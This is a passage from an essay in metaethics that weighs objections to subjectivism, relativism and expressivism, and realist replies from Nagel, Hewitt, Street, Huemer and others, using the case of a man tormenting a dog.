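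The best-known objection to these views is that they make morality far too permissive. If right and wrong depend on our attitudes, then genocide, slavery and torturing babies for fun would apparently be permissible wherever people approved of them. Erdur, in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, reports the usual verdict that a world where most people approved of such things would be a world of morally corrupt people.

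*Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible* distinguishes agent relativism, on which we judge a person by that person's own standards, from appraiser relativism, on which we judge by ours. If agent relativism is true, a racist who lives up to his own standards acts rightly. But a subjectivist who says "this is wrong" is talking about her own disapproval, which the racist's approval doesn't change. In the essay's example, an attacker with a flamethrower sincerely believes that it is his duty to burn the author alive. A subjectivist can accept that the attacker approves of the plan, say that it is wrong, and fight him off. Relativism doesn't require her to be tolerant, because tolerance is itself a value that she may or may not hold.

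Foot can also answer the objection. On her view, people who carry out a genocide violate the rules of morality, just as a man who ignores etiquette violates its rules, and she questions only whether the killers must have a reason to care. The objection is harder for Harman to answer. He imagines a second slave-owning society, in which nothing in the shared morality counts against slavery. He thinks we may call that society unjust and its slavery bad, but that it would be inappropriate to say it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves. Many people will find it intolerable not to be able to say this, though Harman also doubts that such a society is likely, since it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slaves.

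The objection is harder to answer if the subjectivist imagines that *she* approved of genocide. If "wrong" means "I disapprove", it seems that genocide would then stop being wrong. Some answer by fixing the standard to the attitudes that the speaker actually has when she speaks. Similarly, someone can say that a song would still be bad even if she were drunk enough to enjoy it, because she is judging it by her sober taste. Like the quasi-realist, the rescuer can judge the imaginary town, where even she enjoys the torture, by her actual attitudes, and truly say that the torture would be wrong there. However, her counterpart in that town could judge by *her* actual attitudes and say just as truly that torturing dogs is fine and would be fine even if everybody objected.

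Erdur's analysis suggests that this reply addresses the wrong question. When we ask "what if most people approved of genocide?", we are really asking whether genocide is wrong because people disapprove of it. Suppose someone claimed that genocide is wrong ultimately because two plus two equals four. We might protest, "So if two plus two weren't four, genocide would be all right?" This protest works, even though two plus two couldn't be anything else, because the arithmetic is plainly irrelevant. Similarly, even if an anti-realist's theory implies that genocide is wrong in every imaginary world, our disapproval still looks like the wrong kind of thing to make it wrong.

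Preference-based anti-realists can borrow the reply to Blanshard's rabbit, that explaining what "wrong" means is different from explaining what makes something wrong. Erdur doubts that a claim about the nature of all wrongness can be neutral about why things are wrong. This doubt is reasonable when a theory says that being wrong is the same as being disapproved of by the speaker. It has much less force against Finlay. If an act is wrong because it leads to suffering, and the speaker's concerns only make suffering the topic of conversation, then her concerns needn't be part of what is wrong with the act.

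The objection may not help realists much, because Erdur makes the same complaint against them. If they hold that genocide is wrong ultimately because an independent reality makes it wrong, they too are appealing to something other than what happens to the victims.

### Do the rescuer and the torturer disagree?

The other standard objection is that preference-based views eliminate moral disagreement. If the rescuer's "this is wrong" and the torturer's "no, it isn't" only report the speakers' own attitudes, both statements are true.

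One reply borrows Stevenson's idea of disagreement in attitude, which doesn't require incompatible claims. J. David Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism* contrasts the Kikuyu, who accept female circumcision, with the Mbuti, who condemn it. On a relativist view, each group may be speaking truly about what is wrong by its own morality, but they still disagree practically about how to treat young women. *Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible* adds that we often say we agree about preferences. When its author mentioned preferring smaller noodles, a friend answered "I agree", but wasn't confirming a fact about the author's tastes.

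Finlay (2017) reports that some relativists now argue that much ordinary moral disagreement doesn't involve incompatible claims. He quotes Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe, who think that a theory has a problem if it implies that every moral disagreement involves such claims. According to the Substack essay, their experiments indicate that people think two speakers can disagree even if neither rejects a claim that the other accepts.

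Harman replies that when two relativists argue about whether it is wrong to hurt animals, each assumes that the other accepts the same basic demands, and relative to those demands they can't both be right. If they discover that their demands differ, they have been talking past each other and have to stop speaking as if they shared them. This works for the man who loves his own dog, but it gives a strange result for the man who has never cared about any animal, because the rescuer has to withdraw her criticism on learning that he is worse than she thought. As a remedy, Harman later suggested, in a note on relativism and truth, introducing a second way of talking in which a speaker assesses other people's moral claims by her own framework.

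None of these replies quite captures the rescuer's conviction that the torturer is *mistaken*. A quasi-realist can say that he is mistaken, because for her saying so is another way of taking sides against him. A simple subjectivist has to admit that the torturer's statement "it isn't wrong" was true. The Substack essay points out that this concedes very little, because the statement means only that he doesn't disapprove. It also admits that if people who argue about abortion think at least one of them must have a false belief, subjectivism has trouble explaining what they mean.

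Harman avoids that problem by recommending a new usage. He allows that ordinary speakers may assume that the same demands apply to everyone. Someone who stops believing this can give up moral language or, as Harman prefers, revise it, just as Einstein kept using the words "mass" and "simultaneous" after rejecting an assumption behind them. Pointing out how people ordinarily talk can't refute this proposal, although *What Is Harman Style Relativism* objects that he hasn't said enough about what the revised sentences mean for anyone to assess them. The proposal also brings him close to an error theorist who keeps the old words and replaces the old beliefs.

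### The test sentences

All of these anti-realists can say "this is wrong" and "it is true that it is wrong", and mean "true" as fully as a realist does. Harman would object only if the rescuer added "and it's wrong *of you*" to a man whom no moral consideration could move. But on most versions of the view, she must allow that the torturer could truly say the opposite by a different standard.

A preference-based anti-realist can say that an action "would be wrong even if everyone approved" if she judges the imagined case by her actual attitudes, or by an end such as the relief of suffering, which everyone's approval does nothing to serve. But her statement is true because of her own standard, so she is not claiming that the action is wrong independently of any observer.

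"You have a reason to stop, whatever you want" is the sentence that preference-based anti-realists most clearly have to give up. Foot, Harman and Street all think that the torturer's reasons depend on what he cares about. Finlay can allow that he ought to stop, whatever he wants, in the sense that sparing the dog requires stopping, but the sentence seems to be about a different sort of reason. The rescuer can instead say "you have a reason to stop" and tell him what it is. This will be false of some torturers, whereas the original sentence was meant to apply to all of them.

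On simple subjectivism, "even my deepest moral view might be mistaken" could be true only if the rescuer had misread her own feelings. Versions that appeal to better information or to reflection allow for other mistakes. She might hold that only pain matters, realize on reflection that this clashes with nearly everything else she values, and give it up. But even on these versions, she can't make sense of the possibility that her values are fully informed, fully coherent, and still wrong.

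All of these anti-realists can accept the easy reading of "a fact that no attitude creates explains why it is wrong", since the dog's agony counts against the act by any standard the rescuer is likely to use. A simple subjectivist must reject the hard reading, where the wrongness is itself a fact that no attitude creates, because she thinks the wrongness consists in her disapproval. Finlay comes closer to accepting it. No attitude creates the fact that the man's act causes suffering, and if the conversation is about suffering, the wrongness is just that fact. The rescuer's attitudes explain only why she chose to talk about suffering rather than how much fun the man was having.

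## Whether there is observer-independent badness to appeal to

A preference-based anti-realist runs out of reasons to offer a man who has never cared about any animal. The rescuer could give him another reason if the dog's pain were bad regardless of what anyone wanted. Realists who look for such badness usually start with pain, because it is hard to doubt that pain is bad while feeling it. Street (2006) admits in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that pain is among the strongest temptations to realism, but thinks people should resist it.

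### Three claims about the dog's pain

People who call the dog's pain objectively bad may be making any of three claims:

1. The pain is bad for the dog.
2. The pain is bad in itself, whatever anybody thinks about it.
3. Other people have a reason to prevent it.

Anti-realists can grant that the pain is bad for the dog. The dog hates the pain and is struggling to get away, which is enough to make the pain bad for it on a view that derives reasons from wants. An error theorist might avoid the word "bad", but she can say that the dog desperately wants the pain to stop.

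Anti-realists do dispute that the pain is bad in itself, because they think its badness depends on somebody's attitude, perhaps the dog's own. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an online essay defending realism, argues against them with the example of dinosaurs that had their throats torn out long before anyone could make a moral judgement. It seems obvious that their agony was bad. The essay concludes that anti-realists get the explanation backwards, since we think pain is bad because it is bad. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that badness requires someone present to judge it. It is less effective against expressivists, who can disapprove of a dinosaur's agony just as they disapprove of the agony of Blanshard's trapped rabbit.

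Whether other people have a reason to prevent the pain is a separate question. Someone who loves animals has a reason to help even if no pain is bad in itself, and a realist might hold that each creature's pain gives an observer-independent reason only to that creature. Skarsaune draws the same distinction in *Darwin and Moral Realism*. If an aspirin would stop my headache, I have a reason to take one, but that doesn't show that you have a reason to give me one. The torturer can agree that the pain is bad for the dog, since that is why he enjoys it. To argue with him, a realist has to show that the pain also gives him a reason to stop.

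In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel tried to show that pain is bad in a way that doesn't depend on who is judging it. He began with the sufferer, who, in words that Skarsaune quotes, "wants to be rid of this pain unreflectively", without first consulting his principles or working out the pain's consequences. Nagel thought we should trust this reaction unless we have a positive reason to think it an illusion. If the sufferer then steps back and thinks of himself as just one person among many, the pain seems no less dreadful. He objects to the pain itself, not to its being his, so Nagel concluded that anyone has a reason to want it to stop.

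This describes well how people in agony see their situation. But most people who step back in this way also find that pain loses some of its urgency, which is why a stranger's toothache rarely troubles them. Nagel could say they have failed to appreciate what the toothache is like. An anti-realist will say they appreciate it well enough but care less, and that nothing about the toothache obliges them to care more.

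### Badness as something we feel

In her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, Hewitt (2008) argues that the badness of pain is a quality of the experience, part of what pain feels like. (Hewitt later took the name Rawlette, and both Nagel and Street advised the dissertation.) She holds that disgust, grief and fear share this quality, that all pleasant experiences share an opposite one, and that we get our concepts of good and bad from feeling these qualities. The dog's pain would then be bad even if neither the dog nor anyone else judged it to be, because the badness is in what the dog feels. This would also answer Mackie's complaint that values are unlike anything else we know of, because everyone would have felt them.

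Reports from some patients on morphine seem to be a problem for this theory. These patients say they still have the pain but no longer mind it, and patients have said much the same after lobotomies. Street thinks such cases support the idea that pain has two parts, a sensation and a reaction against it, and that the badness depends on the reaction. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard similarly points out that lying down can make pain less horrible without changing the sensation. Hewitt agrees that there are two parts, but says the reaction is itself a feeling, and that this feeling is what is bad. On her account, morphine removes the badness by removing that reaction.

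Against the objection that the reaction is only a tendency to avoid things, Hewitt collects cases in which feeling or avoidance occurs without the other. When a person's spinal cord has been severed, a leg may still jerk away from something harmful although the person feels nothing. Newborn babies can't plan an escape, and at first they cry only by reflex, but we still think they can feel pain. One patient smiled and laughed when a researcher stimulated her brain, but one day she said angrily that she was fed up and did not enjoy it at all. In other patients, brain stimulation has caused a dread that was not about anything, which suggests that a bad feeling need not be a judgment about something else.

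The laughing patient is weak evidence, since she may have enjoyed the stimulation until she got tired of it. But together the cases make it plausible that unpleasantness is something we feel and not just something we do. An anti-realist can accept this and still ask why an unpleasant feeling is *bad*, in the sense that there is a reason to prevent it whatever anyone wants. G. E. Moore argued more generally that it always makes sense to ask whether something pleasant is good. Hewitt replies that the question seems open partly because we also use "good" and "bad" for how things are overall. A vaccination, for example, can be worth having even though it hurts. She thinks the question is no longer open if we set aside the effects and consider only the feeling.

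Much of the dispute depends on whether Hewitt is right that introspection reveals observer-independent badness in pain. Someone in pain knows directly that it is horrible, but it is less clear that they also know directly that it ought not to exist. Hewitt and Street have presumably felt similar pains, but only Hewitt finds observer-independent badness in them, so introspection is unlikely to settle the matter.

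Hewitt also argues that pain gives everyone a reason to prevent it. When we are in pain, she says, we feel that anybody who can help should help. She argues that this feeling is simply that something ought not to be happening, and since it doesn't refer to a particular person, it applies equally to everyone who could stop the pain. But a feeling that doesn't refer to anyone might instead give no one a reason to act. Hewitt accepts that a man could know all about the dog's suffering, have nothing in his character that made him care, and reason correctly from his own motives that he should carry on. She thinks he would still have a reason to stop.

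Hewitt's view also implies that the torturer's enjoyment counts in favour of what he is doing, although the dog's agony outweighs it. If the dog's pain is bad in itself, then the torturer's pleasure is good in itself, and Hewitt thinks we should add up all the good and bad feelings an act produces. The rescuer may not like this, since most people would say that the man's enjoyment makes the act worse.

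### Would we believe this anyway?

Street argues that realists can't explain how we could have come to know observer-independent moral truths. She starts by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Humans in every culture tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness with kindness. We could have believed that strangers come first and that we should repay kindness with injury, but creatures with those tendencies would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help other chimpanzees that have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks we inherit simple feelings of being pulled towards some acts and away from others, rather than moral judgements themselves, and that our judgements grow out of these feelings. She admits that the biology is speculative and makes her argument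 conditional on the biology being roughly right.

Realists must then say how this influence is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street says, it is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would reach Bermuda only by extraordinary luck, and we should likewise expect most of our values to be mistaken.

Suppose instead that there is a relation, because ancestors who could grasp moral truths were more likely to survive. This kind of explanation works well for our ability to detect lions, since believing that a lion is nearby helps only if there is one. But parents who felt they ought to look after their children would have had more surviving descendants whether or not the feeling was correct, so we can explain why people have such feelings without assuming that any moral claim is true. Nor does it help to say that moral knowledge is a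 by-product of some other ability, as our knowledge of astrophysics is. Street replies that the other ability would already have to include some capacity to grasp moral truths, whose origin realists would still have to explain.

Anti-realists avoid the problem. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, and evolution shaped our attitudes, it is no coincidence that the two match.

Realists can respond by looking for a moral belief that evolution would not have favoured. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* reports that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer choose the principle that everyone's well-being matters equally. Anyone who followed this principle would have been at a disadvantage in the competition to survive. But the principle doesn't tell us what to do until we know what well-being is, and natural selection could easily have led us to think that pain is bad for us. So realists still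 have to defend the claim that pain is bad.

Street presents them with a second dilemma, about whether a sensation must bother the creature that has it to count as pain.

Suppose a sensation can be bad whether or not the person minds it. She imagines a patient with a broken leg whose medication stops the sensation from bothering him, and who then takes a miracle drug that makes him enjoy it. The realist would have to say that the sensation is still bad and still gives him a reason to get rid of it, which is hard to believe. He would also have to explain why the sensations we evolved to dislike happen to be the ones that are bad.

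If, on the other hand, a sensation does have to bother the creature to count as pain, then pain is bad at least partly because the creature minds it. Street counts minding as an evaluative attitude, so she concludes that the badness of pain depends on our attitudes.

Skarsaune thinks that realists can accept this. They say that the badness of pain is independent of our beliefs and judgements, but few have claimed that it is independent of whether we mind the pain. Nagel and Derek Parfit both described pain as involving aversion or dislike, and both were realists about its badness. Skarsaune also thinks that Street doesn't distinguish carefully enough between disliking a sensation, feeling an urge to escape it, taking it to be a reason for acting, and judging that it is bad. An animal without concepts can dislike a sensation and try to escape it, but it can't make judgements.

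He seems to be right, because observer-independence was meant to rule out dependence on onlookers, and the dog isn't an onlooker. But if pain is bad for the dog because the dog minds it, a preference-based theory explains that just as well as a realist one.

Skarsaune also suggests how evolution could have given us true moral beliefs without anyone detecting moral truths. Evolution has made harmful things painful. If pain is usually bad for whoever has it, then by making burns hurt, evolution both made them bad for us and led us to think they were bad. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony. If pain isn't usually bad, a large share of our beliefs about what is good and bad are false whichever theory we hold, so this result is no objection to realism. Our other evolved tendencies are easier to resist. Repaying ill with ill is wrong in Christian ethics, for instance, and many people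 reject the tendency to treat outsiders as less important.

This defence assumes that pain is bad but doesn't explain how we know it. Realists can reply that we know it from direct experience. A man with toothache thinks it is awful because he can feel it, and learning why his ancestors evolved to have toothaches gives him no reason to doubt this. The reply is convincing about the awfulness. But evolution might also have made him certain that his toothache mattered objectively, whether or not it did, so that certainty is open to Street's challenge.

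The exchange is also about a creature's own pain. Street chose this case because she thought it was the hardest one for her view, and that if realism failed there, it would fail for claims about other people's pain too. Even if realism succeeds there, it doesn't follow that it succeeds for other people's pain. Skarsaune's harmony explains why each of us would be right to avoid our own pain, but the torturer already avoids his own and needs a reason to care about the dog's.

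### Huemer's proof

Huemer tries to establish moral realism from the mere fact that nobody has conclusively refuted it. He argues that if it might be true, then it is true, at least in a limited form.

The proof is about what it makes sense for people to do given what they know. Huemer imagines a thirsty man, Thurston, who justifiably believes the glass in front of him is full of water. It is actually full of petrol. Thurston has what Huemer calls a first-person reason to drink, because drinking makes sense from his point of view. There is also a third-person reason for him not to drink, even though he is unaware of it.

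The main premise is the Probabilistic Reasons Principle. It applies when you would have a reason to do something if you knew a certain claim was true, and no reason not to do it if you knew the claim was false. The principle says that in such cases, any reason to believe the claim gives you some reason to act. If Jack likes firing his gun at random in the woods, the chance that he will hit somebody is a reason for him not to. If Lisa is about to order lamb chops and remembers that there are arguments against eating meat, the chance that those arguments are right is a reason for her to order something else.

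The condition about knowing that it isn't a fact excludes cases where the reasons cancel out. If you are stuck outdoors worrying about meteors, you have no reason to walk to another spot that is just as exposed, because a meteor might hit you there too.

Huemer applies the principle in what he calls the Anti-Torture Argument:

1. The Probabilistic Reasons Principle is true.
2. If we knew that torturing babies was objectively wrong, we would have a reason not to do it.
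3. If we knew that it *wasn't* objectively wrong, this would give us no reason to do it.
4. We have some reason to believe that torturing babies is objectively wrong.

Therefore, we have a reason not to torture babies.

Even an error theorist can accept the claim about knowing that torture is wrong, because it is true by Huemer's definition and doesn't imply that anything *is* objectively wrong.

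It seems obvious that we would have no reason to torture if it weren't wrong. Huemer considers a possible counterexample, a sadist named Sadie who would love to torture babies and holds back only because she thinks it would be wrong. He replies that her reason to torture would come from her desires, not from the fact that torture wasn't wrong. Even if Sadie were a counterexample, he would need the argument to work for only one person.

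Finally, we only need to accept that realism might be true to have some reason to believe that torture is objectively wrong, because if anything is objectively wrong, torturing babies presumably is. We also don't need to assume that our moral intuitions are reliable, only that they might be.

Few people would deny that we have a reason not to torture babies, but Huemer makes a controversial claim about what kind of reason it is. He argues that none of his premises depends on the agent's interests or desires, or on observers' attitudes to torture. The conclusion follows from the premises, so if it depended on someone's attitude, removing that attitude would make one of the premises false. Since the premises don't depend on attitudes, neither does the conclusion. So at least one reason is unselfish, categorical and observer-independent, which is all Huemer means by moral realism. He also argues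 more briefly that our reason not to torture babies is that torturing them might be objectively wrong, and that this reason doesn't appeal to anyone's desires or attitudes.

Even if the proof succeeds, the reason may be very weak. The less likely it is that torture is objectively wrong, the weaker the reason, and if a torturer justifiably thought the chance was tiny, his enjoyment might outweigh the reason. The reason is also only first-person. The proof doesn't show that torture is objectively wrong, and someone could accept every step while thinking that very unlikely. Huemer concedes that some people will find this form of realism disappointing. He is more interested in the theory that all reasons depend on desires, which a single exception would refute, however weak.

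### Two objections to the proof

The objection Huemer takes most seriously is about uncertainty over theories of reasons. When Jack fires his gun, he risks hitting someone, which everyone agrees would matter, but the torturer is unsure whether a certain kind of reason exists at all. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how a ten per cent chance that it does could give him a reason to stop. Someone who stopped because of that chance would be acting on the thought "I might have a reason to stop", as though being rational were a separate goal.

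But the fact that the reasons favour an act doesn't seem to be another reason for it. If it were, an option that was only slightly better would become much better once we counted the fact that it was better. Having a reason to act would also give us a further reason to act, and so on for ever. The fact might count as a reason for people who want to be rational, but then that reason would depend on a desire.

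Huemer replies with two stories about buttons. In the first, God shows you a red button and tells you that pressing it would be good for you, but only by serving interests you don't know you have. It seems prudent to press it. None of the interests you know about can be your motive, so your motive must be a general concern for your own good. Huemer thinks this concern is part of being prudent.

In the second story, God shows you a blue button and says only that you have most reason overall to press it, for reasons you don't currently recognise. It seems rational to press this one too. Huemer concludes that caring about doing what you have most reason to do is part of being rational, not an optional desire. As for double counting, he says the extra reasons get all their force from the original one, so we shouldn't add them up. The endless series is harmless, like the series "it is raining",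 "it is true that it is raining", and so on.

The blue button doesn't clearly help him. A person who thinks all reasons depend on desires would also press it, assuming it served something she would want if she knew more. For a fair test, God would have to add that it served nothing she wanted or ever would want, however well informed she was. Many people would then be much less sure that she should press it.

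Francén (2024) makes a different objection in *A Failed Proof of Moral Realism*, accepting the Anti-Torture Argument but denying that Huemer has shown the Probabilistic Reasons Principle to be observer-independent. Huemer says that the principle applies to people whatever they desire. A relativist can agree, because her society's standards might require everyone to take moral risks seriously, including people who don't want to. An expressivist can say that accepting the principle means approving of taking such risks seriously. On both views, the principle applies to the torturer whatever he desires, but its authority still comes from the attitudes of the people who judge him, so Huemer has shown at most that the reason is categorical.

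Huemer points out that the principle wouldn't become false if we started to approve of torturing babies. But as Francén says, no anti-realist thinks the principle depends on our attitudes to torture. If it depends on any attitudes, it depends on our attitudes to acting on uncertain moral reasons.

Huemer also argues that the principle covers reasons of every kind, including reasons for belief, so anyone who denies its objectivity must be an anti-realist about all reasons. Francén replies that someone could accept an observer-independent version of the principle for beliefs and reject one for morality. The parity argument against error theory casts doubt on whether people can treat the two so differently. But if Huemer needs that argument, it provides most of the support for his conclusion, and his proof adds little.

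The shorter argument has a similar flaw. It is an objective fact that punching someone in the face hurts, and most anti-realists would say that this is a reason not to do it. They deny only that its *being a reason* is an objective fact. They can say the same about the fact that torture might be objectively wrong.

Francén's criticism seems correct. The proof relies on a principle about reasons, and realists and anti-realists disagree about whether such principles hold independently of observers. The criticism does not defeat the Anti-Torture Argument, which an anti-realist can still use. If the torturer has any doubts about what he is doing, the rescuer can tell him that he may be doing something terrible and that this possibility is a reason to stop, without claiming to have proved that anything is objectively wrong.

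### Erdur's argument against both sides

Erdur thinks that even if realists proved there was an independent moral reality, they would be making a moral mistake to say that genocide is wrong because of it.

Erdur's argument starts from the point that people can be mistaken about *why* an act is right or wrong, even when they are right that it is. Suppose a man permissibly kills an attacker in self-defence. Someone who thinks the killing is permissible because it happened on a Tuesday has the right verdict but has made a moral mistake. We can also ask why self-defence matters. A utilitarian might say that killings in self-defence cause less suffering than other killings, while a Kantian might say that everyone could follow the same rule. Erdur thinks that realism and anti-realism answer the last question in this series, which is what ultimately makes anything right or wrong. Anti-realists say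 our judgements do, and realists say an independent reality does.

She then asks realists to imagine a genocide that involves just as much suffering as a real one, but with no independent reality to make it wrong. Surely it would still be wrong. Realists might say that no such genocide is possible, but Erdur has already answered this objection with her example about two plus two, because she is asking what is morally relevant. Genocide is wrong because of the pain, suffering and loss it involves, and it doesn't matter whether these are bad according to an independent reality. She concludes that we should reject both realism and anti-realism, and stop giving justifications once any further one would be less plausible than what we have already said.

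Realists don't have to accept this description of their view. They can define realism by what moral truth does *not* depend on. Skarsaune, for instance, defines it as the view that facts about value are independent of our beliefs or judgements. This doesn't imply that their independence is what makes genocide wrong. A dog can be ill whatever its owner thinks, but it is ill because of an infection, not because its illness is independent of the owner's opinion. A realist can say that genocide is wrong because of the suffering, and that this explanation would be right even if nobody believed it.

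Erdur accepts that someone who merely denied that wrongness comes from our judgements would not be mistaken. She thinks that leading realists go further, because they say that nothing can be genuinely wrong unless it is wrong independently of what we judge. But this makes independence a necessary condition for wrongness, and a necessary condition needn't be what makes an action wrong. For example, your aunt's will is valid only if nobody forged her signature, but you inherit her house because she left it to you.

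Her objection works better against realists who think that the victims' suffering needs something else to back it up. If the rescuer said that an independent moral reality forbade the torture, the torturer could reasonably ask what that had to do with the dog. Hewitt has an easy answer, because she thinks the badness *is* part of the dog's agony. Naturalists who identify wrongness with causing avoidable suffering can say something similar. Non-naturalists can say that the agony makes the act wrong, but since they think wrongness is a further property, they still have to explain why that property matters in addition to the agony.

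Expressivists can likewise reply as they did about Blanshard's rabbit, and agree that genocide is wrong because of the suffering it causes.

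## Whether an expressivist's "objectively wrong" says as much as a realist's

An expressivist can agree with a realist that genocide is wrong because of the suffering it causes, and that it would be wrong even if everyone approved. Some critics conclude that she has become a realist without admitting it. Others think that she is still only talking about her own attitudes, or that she can't allow for how badly mistaken she might be.

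### How far minimalism spreads

Minimalism about truth lets the rescuer go from "this is wrong" to "it is true that this is wrong". Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, shows that she can make further claims in the same way. If it's true that tormenting the dog is wrong, she can hardly deny that it's a fact. She can also say that the tormenting has the property of being wrong. If a belief is just a judgement that can be true or false, her judgement is a belief. And because her opposition is unconditional, she can say that the wrongness doesn't depend on her mind. Each of these claims expresses the same disapproval as her original judgement.

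In 2004 James Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism. Philosophers used to tell realists from expressivists by asking whether there are moral facts and whether moral judgements are beliefs. Quasi-realists now say yes to both. Realists may reply that by "fact" they mean something stronger, a part of reality that our moral beliefs have to match. But thoroughgoing minimalists say they can't make sense of this stronger notion, so the two sides have no agreed way to state their disagreement.

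Dreier's test distinguishes realists from expressivists by how they explain what it is to have a moral belief, not by whether they use the words "true" and "fact". As Camil Golub puts it in *Metasemantic Expressivism and the Question of Realism, Part 2*, realists appeal to moral facts and properties in this explanation, while expressivists appeal to desire-like attitudes. Suppose the rescuer believes that there is a dog in front of her. It would be hard to explain what makes this a belief about a dog without mentioning dogs, since she learned the word from dogs and usually has the belief when one is there. A realist expects a similar explanation of her belief that the tormenting is wrong, but an expressivist doesn't. The expressivist will still say that the tormenting is wrong, but as a moral remark and not as part of the explanation.

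This seems to identify a real difference, though error theorists complicate it. They think no act is wrong, so they can't explain anyone's moral beliefs by citing wrong acts. Yet they aren't expressivists, because they think moral beliefs are about wrongness, just as beliefs about witches are about witches. So it's better to ask whether an explanation of moral judgement has to say what the judgement represents than whether it has to mention facts that exist.

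Repeating what realists say can also create problems for quasi-realists. In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) describes an argument by Street that quasi-realists face the same difficulty with evolution as realists. If the rescuer says that wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, she seems to need to explain why natural selection would have given her attitudes that match it. Gibbard replied by distinguishing two kinds of realism. "Vast" realists treat moral judgements as indicators of separate facts, much as a thermometer reading indicates the temperature, so they have to show that these judgements are reliable. "Tempered" realists have standards for when to trust a judgement but don't treat it as a reading of something separate. Gibbard wants to imitate only tempered realism, so he doesn't aim to say everything a realist might say. His position fits well with Dreier's answer, because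 the temperature explains a thermometer's reading, and Gibbard doesn't think that wrongness explains our judgements in that way.

Settling the matter would require a full explanation of how people learn the word "wrong", reason with it and act on it. If this can be explained without saying that the word stands for something, expressivists will have shown that their view is workable and distinct from realism. For the reasons Schroeder gives, they still lack the part about reasoning.

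### Lewis's charge of make-believe

David Lewis published a paper in 2005 called "Quasi-Realism Is Fictionalism". The title looks like a blunder. A fictionalist says that eating people is wrong without believing it, whereas a quasi-realist sincerely disapproves of eating people and thinks that the sentence needs nothing more. But Schwarz, in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*, argues that Lewis was not talking about sentences of that kind. Lewis used "moral realism" as a label for a particular theory, that there are properties we can detect, and that detecting them in something inevitably makes us favour or oppose it. He then supposed that quasi-realism had succeeded so completely that its defenders could repeat even this. Schwarz reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

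1. Moral realists are committed to the theory about detecting properties.
2. If quasi-realism succeeds, quasi-realists may say whatever realists say, including this theory.
3. Quasi-realists don't believe the theory.

So when they say it, they are only making believe.

Schwarz's most awkward example is "Hume's projectivist account of morality is deeply mistaken". Hume thought that we project our feelings onto the world, and a realist will say he was wrong. A quasi-realist who repeats everything realists say would have to say this too, although Blackburn presumably thinks Hume was largely right.

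Blackburn replied that he wants to vindicate ordinary moral talk, not philosophers' theories about it. Schwarz doubts that Blackburn can separate the two. Blackburn wants people to be able to say that acts have the property of being wrong, that whether they have it is independent of us, that we can recognise it, and that anyone who recognises it will inevitably oppose the act. Lewis's theory seems to follow from these claims. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests that Blackburn's account of moral reasoning might block the inference. Schwarz answers that quasi-realists aim to explain the inferences people ordinarily make, so they can't simply reject one.

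Blackburn may not need to, because his claims imply only that whoever recognises an act's wrongness *has* an attitude against it. Lewis's theory adds that detecting the wrongness *produces* the attitude. For an expressivist, thinking an act wrong consists in being against it, so there is no further attitude for the detecting to produce. She can therefore accept everything on Blackburn's list and sincerely reject Lewis's theory. Once again she and the realist differ over what explains moral judgement.

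Lewis's argument works against anyone who promises to echo realists on every subject, including the history of philosophy. Quasi-realists could answer it for good by saying exactly which sentences they mean to vindicate. Köhler (2021), in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*, makes a start by arguing that expressivists have to account only for claims that make sense in ordinary moral practice, but he admits that nobody has worked out in detail which claims those are.

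### Dworkin and Kramer on questions outside morality

Ronald Dworkin thought that there is no difference between realists and quasi-realists to be found outside morality. Kramer (2017) defends a version of this view in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*. He holds that questions about the nature of morality are themselves moral questions, usually very abstract ones, and that morality is strongly objective.

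Dworkin's argument is easiest to follow in the case of error theory. Some people say it is wrong for universities to favour applicants from disadvantaged groups, some say justice requires it, and others say it is neither wrong nor required, so each university may choose. An error theorist rejects the first two answers. Dworkin concludes that she has to accept the third, which is also a moral position that people defend with moral arguments.

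Michael Smith objected that error theorists don't think anything is morally permissible either. Kramer replies that Mackie's argument from queerness gives them no reason to deny that acts are permissible, because Mackie objected to properties that demand something of us, and permissibility demands nothing. An error theorist could say instead that morality doesn't apply to human conduct any more than it applies to the orbit of Jupiter, so our conduct is neither permissible nor impermissible. Kramer answers that the error theorist would need a new argument for this. Even with one, she would have to say that the Khmer Rouge did not act wrongly in murdering hundreds of thousands of people, and Kramer thinks this denial has disturbing moral implications of its own. An error theorist will answer, as she does about the dog, that she isn't condoning anything.

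Dworkin thought that expressivism was a moral doctrine too, but Kramer treats it as an account of what people are doing when they make moral claims, which leaves open which of those claims are correct. So on his view, a person can be an expressivist about moral talk and a full realist about morality, rather than a quasi-realist.

Köhler divides the work in a similar way. He assigns to metaethics the task of showing that a sentence such as "there are moral facts that are independent of what we think" makes sense if expressivism is true. To show that the sentence *is* true, we have to do moral philosophy and find out whether the best account of what makes acts wrong refers to what anyone thinks of them. On this view, the rescuer who wants to prove that tormenting the dog is objectively wrong should argue, as a realist would, that the dog's pain counts against the act and that public opinion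 doesn't.

Kramer and Köhler argue persuasively that the sentence "it would be wrong even if everyone approved" seems to take a moral stand. But both allow for a non-moral theory of what people are doing when they judge acts wrong, and realists and expressivists can still disagree about that. A realist who wants to disagree about more has to explain what she means by calling wrongness part of reality, without just insisting that the act is wrong. A naturalist who identifies wrongness with causing avoidable suffering can do this easily, but a non-naturalist has no other terms in which to describe wrongness.

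### Does "wrong" report disapproval after all?

The opposite worry is that expressivism collapses into subjectivism, the view that "this is wrong" reports the speaker's own disapproval. Jackson and Pettit (1998) argue that expressivists have no persuasive account of how moral sentences could express attitudes without reporting them. Suikkanen summarises their reasoning in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*. Words have meanings because speakers have in effect agreed on when to use them. If expressivists are right, we have agreed to say "that's wrong" only when we disapprove of something. To keep to this agreement, a speaker has to believe that she disapproves. Jackson and Pettit infer that her sentence is true when that belief is true, and so reports her disapproval.

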